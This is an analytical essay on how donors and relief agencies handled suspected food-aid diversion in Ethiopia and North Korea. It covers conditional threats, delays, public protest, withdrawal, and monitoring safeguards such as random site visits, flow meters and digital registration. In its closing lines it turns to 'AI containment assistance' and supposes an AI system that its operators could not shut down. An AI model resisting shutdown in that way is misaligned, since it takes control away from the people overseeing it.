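When donors and relief agencies had to decide how to respond to suspected diversion, they rarely had proof of it. They could make further aid conditional on better access, hold it back while they investigated, complain in private or in public, or leave. Every option had drawbacks, and hungry people usually suffered from some of them.

### What makes a threat credible

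A donor that threatens to withhold food is threatening to let people go hungry, and the recipient government knows that the donor would rather not. The threat is credible only if the donor can bear the consequences of carrying it out or can reach the victims by another route. It also matters whether other donors would make up the difference. The government can roughly estimate what it stands to lose:

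Expected loss = chance that the donor carries out the threat × aid withheld × share that nobody replaces

Suppose a donor threatens to withhold 100,000 tonnes of grain. If the government thinks there is an even chance that the donor means it, and expects other donors to replace 60 per cent, its expected loss is 0.5 × 100,000 × 0.4, or 20,000 tonnes. If it were certain that the donor meant it and that no other donor would replace the grain, its expected loss would be the full 100,000 tonnes.

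The formula leaves out how much the government wants the aid. A government indifferent to its hungry people loses little when food aid stops, though it may still miss the foreign currency and the grain for its militias.

### The American plan for a road into Tigray

In September 1984 USAID began discussing a much larger cross-border operation, possibly bigger than the relief effort on the government side. Human Rights Watch describes the plans from documents that the journalist Paul Vallely obtained. The most ambitious would have cost more than $100 million and included a road from Sudan into central Tigray. The most modest was to give the rebels' relief associations 240 trucks. USAID used the idea as a bargaining tool, warning that the United States would put major resources into feeding the rebel-held areas unless Ethiopia allowed more access from its own side.

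This was a much better threat than withholding food, because carrying it out would have fed people. It would also have hurt the Derg, which did not want its enemies' territory well supplied. In December 1984 the acting foreign minister rejected an American approach about getting food across the lines as a proposal for "an arrangement with criminals". The following month, according to Binet, the government seized a cargo of food bound for the rebel zone.

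But the United States was not ready to carry out the threat. It needed a charity to run the operation, and the American agency CARE refused in March 1985. All the food would have had to go through Sudan, where an uprising in April overthrew President Nimeiri, an American ally who was hostile to Mengistu. The new rulers hoped for better relations with Ethiopia. The other big donors, notably the UN, kept giving to the government side regardless of American demands. The State Department also realised that neither rebel front was ideologically suited to be an American proxy against a communist government.

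As the Ethiopian army advanced in Tigray, more hungry people could be reached from the government side. The United States turned to Food for the North, the programme that put American charities in garrison towns. It committed itself before settling the terms, and so largely gave up its threat before getting much in return. The relief associations finally received 150 trucks in late 1985, fewer than the most modest plan had called for. For most of that year the Tigrayan association ran 55 ageing Fiat trucks, with some help from a smaller Red Cross fleet.

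The threat may have had some effect, since the government agreed in March 1985 to let more food go north. But it allowed this only in areas it clearly controlled, and feeding those areas suited the army anyway. The outcome might have been different if USAID had found a partner and bought the trucks before it started bargaining, because it could then have begun deliveries as soon as the Derg refused.

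Donors had more success when they made a smaller demand together. For months they had separately asked Ethiopia for figures on harvests, food stocks and transport, and the government had refused. In March 1984 the heads of 15 European and North American missions made a joint request, and GAO reports that they got a partial answer. Supplying some figures required little of the government, and it could not set these 15 donors against one another.

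### Food for talks in North Korea

North Korea had no rebel-held territory that donors could supply from a neighbouring country. The nearest equivalent was helping refugees who had already crossed into China. A donor that stopped sending food through the government therefore had no other way to reach most of the hungry.

The main donors also had reasons to keep sending aid. According to *MSF and North Korea 1995-1998* (Binet, 2026), the regional powers and the United States were anxious to prevent a North Korean collapse. They also wanted the country to freeze its nuclear programme and join peace talks, and repeatedly offered food in return.

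MSF's *Chronology of Events 1995-1998* (2026) records one of these bargains. On 8 May 1997 Japan, South Korea and the United States made food aid conditional on North Korea joining peace talks. On 1 July North Korea agreed to hold them, and two weeks later the United States promised grain worth 27 million dollars. This sequence suggests that North Korea would meet conditions that required only a small concession, though it does not prove that food was the reason it agreed. Attending talks was a much smaller concession than opening every county to foreigners, and easier for donors to verify.

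Trading food for talks also weakened any threat to stop aid over monitoring. If Washington had stopped shipments because North Korean officials were choosing which kindergartens WFP could visit, it would have risked the negotiations that the shipments were meant to support.

The donors also could not control the total supply of food. WFP cut 55,000 tonnes under its rule of "no access, no food", but this equalled less than two months of Chinese shipments, which averaged at least 400,000 tonnes a year by WFP's estimate. South Korea also gave food with little monitoring. Even if neither country meant to undermine WFP, North Korea could use their grain to feed its favoured groups while it argued with WFP about access.

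WFP may also have threatened more than it was willing to do. According to the chronology, its director announced on 19 May 1998 that aid would stop unless WFP had access to the entire country. WFP then withheld food only from the counties that stayed closed. This was the more humane policy, but if the North Korean government had taken the announcement literally, it would have learned to doubt WFP's next threat.

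Japan suspended all its food aid to North Korea from the end of August 1998 until December 1999 because North Korea had fired a missile over Japanese territory. Better monitoring of the aid would therefore not have led Japan to resume it.

### Five months for 838 tonnes

Donors could also delay their answers to aid requests. Officials told GAO that USAID normally approved a charity's request for emergency food within two or three weeks. Catholic Relief Services waited five months for an answer to its December 1982 request for 838 tonnes, and six months for an answer to its November 1983 request for 16,000 tonnes.

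The 838 tonnes were meant to feed about 5,000 families in Tigray's capital for nine months, or about 93 tonnes a month. Waiting five months instead of three weeks kept roughly 400 tonnes from them during that time. If thieves had taken 5 per cent of the consignment, the families would have lost 42 tonnes, or about two weeks' supply. Even a 30 per cent loss would have been less than three months' supply. The families could still eat the delayed food when it came, so the delay was not quite the same as a loss, but a family that waited four extra months may have sold its ox or lost a child by then.

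Fear of diversion caused only part of the first delay. USAID also doubted that the charity could deliver and monitor food in the area, until the head of the RRC assured the US embassy that it could. By late March 1983 the responsible USAID office had recommended approval. Then the Sunday Times published its story about European food. USAID took 16 days to ask the embassy about the European inquiry, and the embassy replied the same day that it had found no diversion. Approval came on 7 May, so the newspaper story can explain at most about six weeks of the delay.

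Another cause of the delay was that officials wanted to feed both sides. An interagency group in Washington had agreed to approve the request once it found a suitable programme and charity for the rebel-held areas as well. The aim was reasonable, but it meant that hungry people in a government-held town had to wait while officials made those arrangements.

USAID could move quickly when it wanted to. In July 1983 Catholic Relief Services asked for another 4,500 tonnes for the same programme, more than five times as much as before, and USAID approved the request within nine days. In the meantime, 74 members of the House of Representatives had written to USAID, the Senate had passed a resolution calling for immediate help, and The Washington Post had published a series on the drought, but none of this made the food easier to monitor.

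Allegations about vegetable oil and WFP grain then complicated the November request. A USAID team that visited Ethiopia in December recommended approving all 16,000 tonnes immediately. In January USAID's food office was ready to recommend half, because it did not have enough food for all the requests worldwide. That half was not approved until May.

Delay was a poor way to put pressure on the Derg. A government facing a threat at least knows what it must do to get the food, but the Ethiopian government could have done little to shorten these delays, which mostly depended on inquiries into other consignments and on arguments in Washington.

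### MSF goes public

MSF's French section had been working at Korem since April 1984. By the autumn of 1985 its main dispute with the government was about Kelala, in Wollo, where it was giving food to 10,000 children, about 8,300 of them severely malnourished. The RRC would let MSF hand out rations to take away but not open a centre where the children could stay for treatment. MSF believed a centre would have kept families in a district that officials wanted to empty. It estimated that at least 3,500 of the children had died by December, though it is not clear how it arrived at the number.

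On 22 October MSF's president, Rony Brauman, said in Paris that his organisation would leave unless it could open the centre. Nine days later Dawit, the head of the RRC, promised to authorise it. He was then on a foreign tour, during which he defected, and the centre never opened. In November, after the round-up at Korem, Brauman called for a three-month halt to resettlement and an international inquiry. He demanded that officials move only people who were willing and fit to travel, and that they keep families together.

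On 2 December the RRC wrote that it had "accepted your organization's repeated offer to withdraw". This was sarcastic, but it showed a weakness in MSF's position, because a threat to leave works only on a government that wants the agency to stay.

MSF lost its four medical and feeding programmes, and the government froze its bank account. The foreign staff flew home, but the Ethiopian staff, who numbered between 250 and 400 by different accounts, could not. MSF's administrator said many had been beaten, some were in prison, and others had been caught up in resettlement. With the account frozen, he could not pay them what they were owed. He gave the UN a list of their names and asked it to watch over them, but was not hopeful.

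Brauman later said that an article he wrote for Reader's Digest in October 1986 had made fundraising collapse at several other agencies. He was boasting somewhat, but Action Internationale Contre la Faim (AICF), the main French agency still in Ethiopia, had already been receiving donations marked "not for Ethiopia". The affair left MSF's reputation in France largely intact.

The protest probably did not stop resettlement. The government suspended the programme in early 1986, soon after the European Parliament and USAID had condemned it, and in March Mengistu promised that future moves would be voluntary. Binet mentions the suspension straight after discussing MSF's campaign, and Le Monde wrote in July that MSF had doubtless contributed a good deal to it. But Human Rights Watch says it is widely agreed that the main reasons were the programme's huge expense and poor results.

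The second explanation is more convincing. The government paused resettlement in mid-1985, before MSF's campaign began, and resumed it in November 1987. The programme cost at least 120 million dollars in its first four years, and the settlements were not self-sufficient in food. Protest may still have made the programme harder to fund by discouraging donors. France announced after the expulsion that it would not contribute to resettlement, though Italy generously supported the settlement at Metekel.

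### Private complaints

About 47 private agencies were working in Ethiopia when the government expelled MSF, and most of the others said nothing in public about forced resettlement. Cultural Survival reported that they wanted to help as many people as they could and said a hostile government might restrict or expel them at the slightest provocation. MSF's expulsion made that concern credible.

Carol Ashwood, an Oxfam nurse, said publicly that officials had withheld grain to make people leave, and she thought Oxfam should pull out of the area. Oxfam called her an accurate witness but disagreed about leaving. It complained to the Ethiopian and British governments and would not let officials use its vehicles for resettlement. Oxfam said private representations had so far been more effective than public denunciation, but gave no example of what they had achieved. Save the Children protested privately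 when officials took its trucks to move settlers. When officials took the trucks again, the charity still made no public statement.

The UN also tried a private approach. In late 1985 its food monitor in Wollo reported several cases of force, and the head of the UN relief office passed the report to Mengistu, the one person who could have stopped the abuses. The government responded with an official investigation, which consisted of a tour of transit camps around the provincial capital led by RRC guides. One guide threatened a foreign member of the team who spoke Amharic with expulsion if he made his own inquiries. The team reported that nothing was wrong, which made the abuses harder to prove.

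The killings at Korem in early 1988 tested the agencies again. Seven people died on 3 January while trying to escape resettlement, and five weeks later soldiers shot 20 people there. When foreign relief staff told the BBC about the shootings, the government ordered their agencies to deny them. On 17 February a British parliamentary committee asked a representative of Save the Children what had happened. He replied, "I think we will never know", and said the reports put his organisation in a very difficult position.

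Human Rights Watch concludes that private representations had "absolutely no effect". That may be too strong, because nobody knows what officials would have done without them. Public protest had not prevented the shootings either. But the agencies had kept silent in public in exchange for private access, and there is little sign that this gained them anything beyond permission to go on working.

That permission mattered a great deal to the people the agencies fed. The agencies provided more than half of the relief, which gave them bargaining power that they never used. The government could easily expel one medical charity, but not all the agencies. On 18 December, the association of about 40 agencies in Ethiopia publicly criticised MSF for giving them a bad name. MSF called for a united front the next day, 17 days after its expulsion notice.

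### Leaving North Korea

MSF itself chose to withdraw from North Korea. It had already left once, in February 1996, after the government would not agree to a nutritional survey. It returned in 1997 with staff from its French, Belgian and Dutch sections and signed a one-year agreement to supply medicines, train health workers and help treat malnourished children. By November the programme covered 59 counties.

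In March 1998 two leaders of MSF's French section told the North Korean government that MSF would not continue under existing conditions. In April, however, the French board decided to stay and speak out. On 24 July the government extended the agreement by a month. Its only proposal for the future was that MSF import raw materials so that the state could revive its pharmaceutical industry. Five days later the Dutch section recommended that MSF keep trying to reach the most vulnerable people and decide in advance what would make it leave.

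The government's proposal made some sense, since the country was short of medicines and a working factory could have supplied more than a charity could. But state factories would have made the medicines and state officials would have decided who got them, so MSF would have known even less about the patients than before. Binet records that MSF refused because it did not think this was a job for a medical relief organisation. MSF's last foreign staff left on 30 September.

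MSF called on donors to review their policies and to demand that agencies be able to assess needs freely, reach people directly and check the results. Binet summarizes the appeal more strongly, as a call to stop aid until someone could verify where it went. MSF did not go that far in its written statement, which said that people urgently needed more help, provided it was accountable.

Donors do not seem to have changed much in response to MSF's withdrawal. On the day MSF left, the United States promised North Korea more oil and asked it to solve the access problem so that MSF could return. On 2 October UNICEF and WFP said there was no evidence that aid was being mishandled. Eleven days later WFP's deputy director complained that the government was keeping UN staff out of many counties. MSF lists no donor that cut its aid because of the withdrawal.

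Several other agencies left. Médecins du Monde, another French medical charity, had gone in June 1998, when its agreement was not renewed. Action Against Hunger (formerly AICF) left in 2000 because it could not reach the most deprived people, although it believed that most of the population was still struggling to find enough food. Oxfam withdrew its team of five when officials' attitudes made it impossible to finish a water-purification project, according to The Irish Times' *Oxfam suspends North Korean mission*. Action Against Hunger and Oxfam had both chosen to stay in Ethiopia in 1985.

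CARE announced in April 2000 that it would leave the consortium of American charities in North Korea. It said that nearly four years of talks about access and accountability had not produced acceptable working conditions. McCarthy (2000), in *CARE's Withdrawal from North Korea*, replied that the consortium was largely to blame because it had not followed the agreed procedures for managing and monitoring its farming project. If he was right, CARE was leaving partly because of the consortium's own mistakes. McCarthy also worried that the withdrawal would make American promises of development aid less believable.

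The departures may have encouraged the remaining agencies to be franker. After Oxfam left, they agreed on a joint statement about the "serious obstacles" in their way, according to The Irish Times' *Agencies deplore Korean obstruction*. For years they had avoided public comment because they feared for their programmes. A government that has just lost one agency may hesitate to expel all the others, so this was a safer moment to complain. But the agencies that stayed had the same grievances as those that left, so they might have issued the statement anyway.

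Unlike the agencies that left, Smith recommended that donors keep giving aid and use the contacts it created to build trust. She pointed out that those agencies were a small minority. The slow increase in visits and foreign staff up to 2001 gives her view some support, but it does not show that a medical charity that could not choose its patients was wrong to withdraw.

### Does staying make an agency complicit?

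Brauman's case for speaking out in Ethiopia, even at the risk of expulsion, was that silence would have made MSF an accomplice. He did not set the argument out step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. The government is seriously harming the people the agency came to help.
2. The agency's work contributes to the harm.
3. The agency knows this and cannot prevent it while it stays on the government's terms.
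4. An agency that knowingly contributes to serious harm, when it could stop, shares the responsibility.
5. Therefore an agency that stays on those terms is complicit and ought to leave.

The first premise was true of resettlement, but whether the second was true depends on the programme. At Korem, relief drew thousands of hungry people to a place where militiamen could round them up. At Kelala, by MSF's own account, officials blocked the feeding centre because it would have hindered resettlement. The Belgian section, which worked in Tigray, saw no round-ups in its camp or hospital and had much less reason to think that its clinics were doing harm. The charge applied more strongly to a donor that gave grain directly to the government than to either section.

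The four premises also do not establish the conclusion by themselves, because an agency can share responsibility for a harm and still be right to stay if leaving would be worse. Brauman had two answers to this objection. One was that some things are unacceptable whatever good comes of them. This will not persuade people who think that saving enough lives can justify almost any compromise, and no evidence from Ethiopia could settle the disagreement.

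His other answer was a factual claim, made in July 1986, that aid to Ethiopia was killing more people than it saved. The 975,000 tonnes delivered to the government side in the main relief year could feed about 4.9 million people for a year, at 198 kilograms each. Resettlement killed at least about 50,000 people, by Human Rights Watch's estimate. Even if aid caused all those deaths, it saved more people than it killed if it prevented more than about 10 deaths for every thousand people it could feed. The famine was raising death rates by about 50 per thousand, so relief had to prevent more than about a fifth of the extra deaths, or two-fifths if resettlement killed 100,000 people.

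It is not clear that relief did this. Relief was only a small part of what rural people lived on, and Human Rights Watch thought that a huge relief effort in Darfur, Sudan, in the same period had made little difference to people's chances of surviving. Disease in the crowded relief camps also killed tens of thousands. But aid cannot have caused all the deaths from resettlement, because the government also used soldiers and quotas to move people. Brauman's claim was therefore probably wrong about the relief operation as a whole. It was also weaker by the time he made it, since the government had suspended resettlement months earlier, though settlers were presumably still dying.

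The usual reply to the complicity argument is that leaving abandons the hungry. At a conference in Paris in October 1986, audience members shouted at Brauman, asking how many children MSF's departure had killed. Bob Geldof said that even if MSF's accusations were true, there was a duty to stay and prevent more deaths. The strength of this objection depends on whether another agency takes over the work. MSF's returning staff expected that another agency would continue one of their centres and the rest would probably close. A member of the Belgian section later said that things were back to normal within two weeks. If so, the expulsion did patients little harm and cannot have put much pressure on the government.

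Another objection is that an agency that leaves can no longer see what is happening. MSF knew about the round-ups at Korem because its staff were there. In North Korea its team found children whom the system had excluded entirely, and it circulated a report on them in September 1998, once it had decided to leave. MSF's French section later got most of its information from refugees in China, who could say little about what was happening in most of the country. But staff who stay silent to keep their visas are of limited use as witnesses. The relief workers who told the BBC about the 1988 shootings partly got round this problem by withholding their own names and those of their agencies.

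The complicity argument applies less well to North Korea, because MSF did not know whether its aid was contributing to any harm. Refugees said that aid went first to the army and to people the state considered useful and loyal, but MSF could neither confirm this nor rule it out. Its main public reason for leaving was that it could not do its job. That reason is good enough, and it does not imply that the agencies that stayed were accomplices.

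AICF took a middle course in Ethiopia between staying and withdrawing. Its staff refused to work at Makelle, a main transit centre for settlers, after seeing officials move people by force. They kept working at Rama, in the north, where there was no resettlement and they could help people remain in their own region. AICF therefore stopped work where the case for complicity was strongest, without abandoning everyone else. This approach depended on being able to see which programmes were doing harm, which the agencies in North Korea could not do.

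## Deliveries designed to be hard to capture

Donors use threats and withdrawals after they suspect diversion. They can also plan deliveries so that aid is harder for officials to divert or officials gain less from diverting it. Since the 1990s, donors have tried at least seven such safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Foods the elite would not choose** | Officials and soldiers eating the aid | Resale, and money the government saves |
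| **Monitors who speak the language** | Misleading translation | Places the monitors never see |
| **Short notice and random choice of sites** | Staging a visit | Anything left off the list the monitors choose from |
| **Independent registration of recipients** | Inventing names | What happens after people collect their food |
| **Delivery outside government hands** | Reassignment by officials | Theft by others, and control over where people go |
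| **Checks on households afterwards** | Claiming deliveries that never happened | Why a family is short of food |
| **Release in stages** | Taking the whole consignment at once | Good behaviour that lasts only until the biggest instalment |

### Food for small children

North Korean officials could sell WFP's maize and wheat even if soldiers did not want to eat them. Blended foods, fortified mixtures of cereals with soya or milk for small children and mothers, should be harder to sell to adults. A former head of WFP's North Korean operation wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that people thought officials were less likely to divert blended foods.

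In 2008 WFP planned to make about 55,000 tonnes of blended foods and biscuits in North Korea, according to WFP's *Emergency Assistance to Population Groups Affected by Floods*. The government ran the factories and employed the workers, while WFP supplied the ingredients. WFP budgeted $1,700 a tonne for oil and $341 for cereals, so some of the ingredients were worth stealing before they were mixed.

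Ready-made blended food was also expensive, at 625 dollars a tonne. Shipping added an average of about 207 dollars a tonne, bringing the total to roughly 832 dollars for blended food and 548 for cereals. Even if officials diverted none of the blended food, a donor with a fixed budget would get more tonnes to children by sending cereals, unless officials diverted more than about a third of the cereals. That threshold is slightly above the highest well-supported estimate of diversion in North Korea. The better argument for blended food is that small children need the protein and vitamins.

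The United States also tried to make diversion less harmful. It sent most of its food to the northern provinces, where politically disfavoured people tended to live. Any aid that officials there sold would probably end up in markets that poor people used. Food sold this way helps only people with some money, but the approach does not depend on catching the officials who divert it.

### North Korea's agreements after 2000

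The North Korean government changed WFP's terms several times after 2000. The table compares them, using WFP's own documents where possible.

| | 2005 | May 2006 | June 2008 | April 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign staff** | 32 at year's end | 10 | 59 planned | Up to 59 |
| **Korean speakers** | Some with basic Korean | None | Allowed | Allowed, of any nationality |
| **Notice for a visit** | A week | No figure given | No figure given | 24 hours |
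| **Counties covered** | 160 of 203 | 50 | 131 | 107 of 208 |
| **Visits** | 388 a month on average | Each county once a quarter | Each county twice a month, as planned | No figure given |

The first change came in September 2004, when the authorities cut WFP's visits to about 300 a month, closed some counties and told monitors not to ask questions unrelated to food aid. In 2003 and 2004 WFP had increased its visits from just over 200 a month to more than 500, and its monitors had begun asking families in detail about their income and what they foraged. Banbury, WFP's regional director, said this had made parts of the government uncomfortable.

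WFP stopped deliveries to Chagang province when the authorities closed it in late 2004, and resumed them when it reopened a few months later. A mother there told Banbury that she had taken her four-year-old out of nursery when the food stopped and would now send her back. She spoke during an official visit, but her account suggests that WFP's food had been reaching that nursery. Monitors could learn a lot by asking families what they did when aid stopped, though stopping aid for that purpose would be cruel.

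Household interviews also had problems. Banbury described a woman sitting in her living room with three officials and three WFP staff. He proposed fewer home visits, along with group discussions, three intensive surveys a year, more visits to ration centres and software to track each bag. The government agreed in principle in early 2005.

But on 29 August North Korea told WFP that all international humanitarian work should end by the end of the year. USAID replied on 9 November that it would suspend the undelivered half of a 50,000-tonne pledge if WFP had to stop distributing food or reduce its monitoring further (USAID 2005). The threat was weak because WFP expected about 500,000 tonnes from South Korea and 250,000 from China in 2006, 30 times what the United States was threatening to withhold (*Recovery Assistance for Vulnerable Groups in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, WFP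 2006). According to Human Rights Watch, South Korea made only 20 monitoring trips in 2005, and China probably did no monitoring.

WFP closed its five provincial offices. When it returned in May 2006, it ran a much smaller programme and could have offices only in Pyongyang. KPBS (2006) reported that Banbury thought staff could still track the food. That was optimistic, since they would visit each county only four times a year.

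### The American programme of 2008

By mid-2008 China and South Korea had provided only 110,000 tonnes of food that year, compared with 738,000 in all of 2007. On 16 May the United States announced that it would send 500,000 tonnes over 12 months, about 400,000 through WFP and 100,000 through American charities (USAID, *Resumption of U.S. Food Assistance to the North Korean People*, 2008). WFP signed its own agreement on 27 June, and a ship carrying the first 37,000 tonnes of wheat arrived two days later (Scoop, *New agreement paves way for increased UN food delivery to DPR Korea*, 2008).

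On paper, the new terms raised the number of county visits from about 17 a month (50 counties, each visited once a quarter) to 262 (131 counties, each visited twice a month). The government also gave WFP its first full list of children's institutions and ration centres, which WFP had wanted since the 1990s.

The North Korean government did not fully carry out the agreement. Manyin and Nikitin (2014), in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, write that it disagreed with the United States over how many Korean speakers and Americans could enter the country. This suggests that monitors who understood Korean were a serious safeguard, since the government risked losing the food to limit their number. It may also have feared that they were spies.

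Manyin and Nikitin say the United States sent WFP no more food after August 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009) says the United States suspended the programme in December, so it may have stopped shipping food several months before the formal suspension. By March 2009 WFP was giving incomplete rations to 2 million people instead of full rations to 6.2 million.

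Meanwhile, the United States kept supplying the charities, whose part of the programme was going well. They had Korean-speaking staff and dealt mainly with local officials, who often had more reason to cooperate than the central government did. With two channels, the United States could stop one without stopping the other. But in March 2009 North Korea told the charities to leave by the end of the month, two months early. They had delivered 71,000 tonnes and reached more than 900,000 people.

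Releasing the food in stages limited the loss. The United States had shipped about 170,000 of the 500,000 tonnes when the programme ended. After stopping the charities' work, the North Korean government distributed about 21,000 tonnes of that food itself. Congress later told the State Department to deduct that amount from future aid unless the food had reached the right people. This was a stronger penalty than withholding a fuel subsidy, but the United States sent almost no further aid to deduct it from.

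### Choosing a kindergarten at random

WFP obtained its best terms in April 2011. *Food Insecurity in DPR Korea and EMOP 200266* (2011), a WFP presentation to its board, gives the date as 16 April. Monitors had to give only 24 hours' notice. They could choose which part of a county to visit after arriving there, pick institutions and households at random from the government's list, and visit markets. In the former WFP head's time, staff had sometimes negotiated visits up to a month ahead, and he thought this made it possible to stage most of them.

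Short notice and random choice work much better together. Suppose a county has 200 institutions, half of them short of food, and officials can restock ten in a day. That is enough to hide the shortage if the officials choose which institutions the monitors visit. But if the monitors pick five at random on arrival, 90 of the 200 are still short, and the chance that all five visits miss them is only about 5 per cent.

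This works only if the list is complete, and a government could leave off the institutions it was neglecting. The new terms also covered only WFP. An aid worker told IPS in *Food At Last for the Hidden Hungry* that other agencies still had to give seven days' notice, which was long enough to hide evidence.

Even with the agreement in place, WFP's presentation put the risk as high that conditions in North Korea would prevent full transparency and food would not reach the intended recipients. Donors gave WFP only about 100,000 tonnes, less than a third of what it had planned, so the new terms were tested on a smaller scale than it intended.

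WFP also planned to measure children's upper arms. Like the earlier nutrition surveys, these measurements cannot show whose food a child has eaten, so Brookings' *World Food Day* goes too far in describing them as a way to be sure that food reached the children.

In February 2012 the United States offered North Korea 240,000 tonnes of food chosen to be unattractive to the elite, with nearly 100 Korean-speaking American monitors, or about one for every 2,400 tonnes. In 2008 WFP had planned about 30 monitors for 630,000 tonnes, or one for every 21,000. The American plan was never tested, because the United States cancelled the offer after North Korea launched a rocket in April.

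Manyin and Nikitin argue that North Korea sought aid from whichever donor had the loosest terms. Consistent with this, the government tightened its restrictions from 2004 to 2006, when Chinese and South Korean food was plentiful, and agreed to better terms in 2008 and 2011, when it was scarce. Their argument does not explain why the government closed the charities' successful programme in 2009, when relations with Washington and Seoul were getting worse. Scarcity probably helped WFP obtain good terms, but it did not guarantee that the government would keep to them.

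WFP's 2006 and 2008 plans changed the monitoring rules much more than they changed who controlled the food. The government still took possession at the port or railway and arranged transport inland. WFP still paid 8 dollars a tonne towards fuel, as it had under the 1990s waybill system. The plans made a diversion more likely to be noticed, but officials could still order one.

### Meters on the oil pipes

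Another aid programme in North Korea relied much more on instruments. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its nuclear reactors and the United States promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year for heating and electricity. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), supplied nearly all of it. By July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tonnes, costing $222 million.

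KEDO's oil could go to only seven approved plants, and KEDO put flow meters on the pipes at each of them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), every two weeks North Korean staff faxed KEDO the meter readings and their own measurements of the oil drawn from the tanks. They also mailed the printouts. From 1997 KEDO added recorders that stored daily consumption data, which its contractor downloaded two or three times a year.

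KEDO announced these visits, but advance notice mattered much less than it did for food aid, because officials could not easily change what a recorder had stored in the previous months. KEDO found no sign that anyone had tampered with the equipment. By April 1999 it had spent about 2.4 million dollars on the meters and their maintenance, roughly 1 per cent of the cost of the oil.

Unreliable electricity was the main technical problem. In 1998 the metering equipment worked all year at the Pukchang plant and 96 per cent of the time at Sonbong. Together these two plants used 71 per cent of the oil. At Pyongyang, which used 16 per cent, the equipment was not working for 46 per cent of the year. At Chongjin, which used 5 per cent, it never worked. If each plant burned oil at a steady rate, at least three-quarters of the oil went through a working meter.

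The most suspicious episode came the next year, when Sonbong's equipment stopped on 18 January 1999 and did not work again until 26 April. The plant had reported using about 10,700 tonnes every two weeks in the six months before the failure, but it reported more than 17,300 during the failure, an increase of 62 per cent. The figure dropped to 11,500 once the equipment was working again. Over 14 weeks, the extra reported consumption comes to about 46,000 tonnes, worth nearly 5 million dollars at that year's average cost.

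North Korean officials said the plant had burned more oil because hydropower was short in winter, and some had leaked from an open pit. KEDO could not check either explanation. There had been no similar jump in the three previous winters, and using that much oil would have meant running all three boilers almost continuously at near-record levels. However, the plant had also reported high consumption from April to July 1996, when its meters were working but did not yet have recorders. The jump is good evidence that something was wrong with the figures, but weaker evidence of theft. It was possible to tell that 17,300 tonnes was unusual only because there were years of earlier readings to compare it with.

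Nobody monitored the oil between the ship and the meter. In June 1999 about 110,000 tonnes were in storage, some of it in open pits, and North Korea did not have to keep it separate from other suppliers' oil. A meter could show how much oil a plant had burned, but not who had supplied it. North Korea said it had built up stocks because deliveries were irregular. In some months KEDO sent nothing, but in October 1996 it sent 103,500 tonnes. Donors who release aid in stages may therefore need to keep to a predictable schedule, because irregular deliveries give the recipient a good reason to build up stocks that donors cannot check.

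The State Department said there was some evidence that perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses, but no clear evidence of significant diversion. It also relied on "national technical means", which usually refers to satellites and other intelligence. The choice of fuel also made diversion harder, because heavy oil is hard to turn into petrol or diesel, although ships can burn it.

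Meters suit a product that has to pass through a few fixed points. WFP could not have installed one in every school, kindergarten and hospital, but if the government had agreed, it could have used sealed recorders or independent scales at ports and large warehouses.

### Ethiopia's suspension in 2023

In 2023 donors stopped food aid to Ethiopia and changed how they delivered it before resuming. A two-year war between the federal government and forces led by Tigray's dominant party had ended in a truce in November 2022. USAID and WFP halted food aid to Tigray in the spring because of reports of diversion, then suspended it across the country in June after a wider review.

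Addis Standard's *USAID to resume vital food assistance in Ethiopia following reforms* reports that USAID's Inspector General investigated what happened to food meant for famine-stricken people in Tigray, and that USAID cited evidence of widespread diversion. Neither USAID nor WFP gave details when they announced the national suspension. But VOA's *Ethiopia to Receive Food Aid As WFP Lifts Suspension* describes an internal briefing by a group of donors, which Reuters saw. According to the briefing, USAID believed food had gone to Ethiopian military units in a scheme that federal authorities had helped to organise. USAID's belief deserves some weight because it had investigated, but the briefing does not show how much food the soldiers received or how high up the orders came from.

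WFP's suspension left 3.2 million people without food assistance from June to November, according to Addis Standard's *WFP implements new strategy to resume aid in Ethiopia* (2023). Nearly 900,000 refugees also went without rations until October, including about 35,000 who had recently fled the war in Sudan. UN News' *WFP resumes ‘vital’ food distributions to refugees across Ethiopia* reported that refugees' access to food had worsened in those months. Many of these refugees lived far from Tigray, where the investigation had begun.

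Whether the pause was worth it depends partly on how much food people had been losing:

Months needed to make up the loss = months of pause × share that was arriving before ÷ increase in that share

If half the food was reaching recipients before a five-month pause, they lose 2.5 months of full rations during it. If reforms then raise the share to 90 per cent, recipients gain 0.4 of a month's ration each month and make up the loss in just over six months. If 80 per cent was arriving before the pause, making up the loss takes 40 months. Neither agency announced a diversion rate with the suspension, so outsiders could not do this calculation with real figures. The calculation also leaves out people who died or sold their livestock in the meantime.

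Before restarting, WFP changed how it chose recipients and tracked food. Communities helped identify the neediest households, and WFP registered them digitally. According to WFP, the head of a household presents a QR code, and an enumerator scans it and uploads the family's details and photograph. WFP also tightened its tracking of food between the warehouse and the final delivery. VOA reported that USAID credited the Ethiopian government and aid agencies with "widespread and substantial reforms" to the food aid system.

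Registration of this kind makes it much harder to pad ration lists, as officials in Eritrea had done for the militia, but it does not stop a soldier from taking the food after the family has collected it. Community selection can leave out people their neighbours dislike. A list of hungry families with their photographs would also be dangerous in the hands of a government that wanted to move them by force.

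Both agencies restarted in stages. WFP ran a small test of the system in Tigray, resumed food for refugees in October, and then expanded to Afar, Amhara, Somali and Tigray. It planned to add other areas as each region put the controls in place. USAID also resumed with refugees, and committed to a one-year trial of nationwide aid from December, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to resume food aid across Ethiopia next month* (2023). The end date made it easier to stop aid again, because USAID would have to decide to continue, but the weakness of a fixed trial period was that officials knew when they were being tested.

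### Access in 2026

According to *Nutrition Support for Children and Women* (2013), WFP expected its 2013 programme in North Korea to keep conditions similar to those of 2011. But North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 because of Covid-19, and the last foreign UN staff left in March 2021. The government had not let them return to work by 2025. Unless that has changed in 2026, no foreign monitor is in the country to use the right to visit at 24 hours' notice.

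Ethiopia is much more open than North Korea, and WFP has had foreign staff and its own registration system there since the reforms. However, in July 2025 the US government closed USAID, which had investigated the diversion and set the terms of the 2023 trial, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. WFP's controls can continue without USAID.

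## Applying the lessons to AI containment assistance

A state might ask for AI containment assistance because its operators could not shut down an AI system, or because an AI discovery had put its computers at risk. Like food aid, the help would usually have to go through that state's government, which would control the site, the records and the visas.

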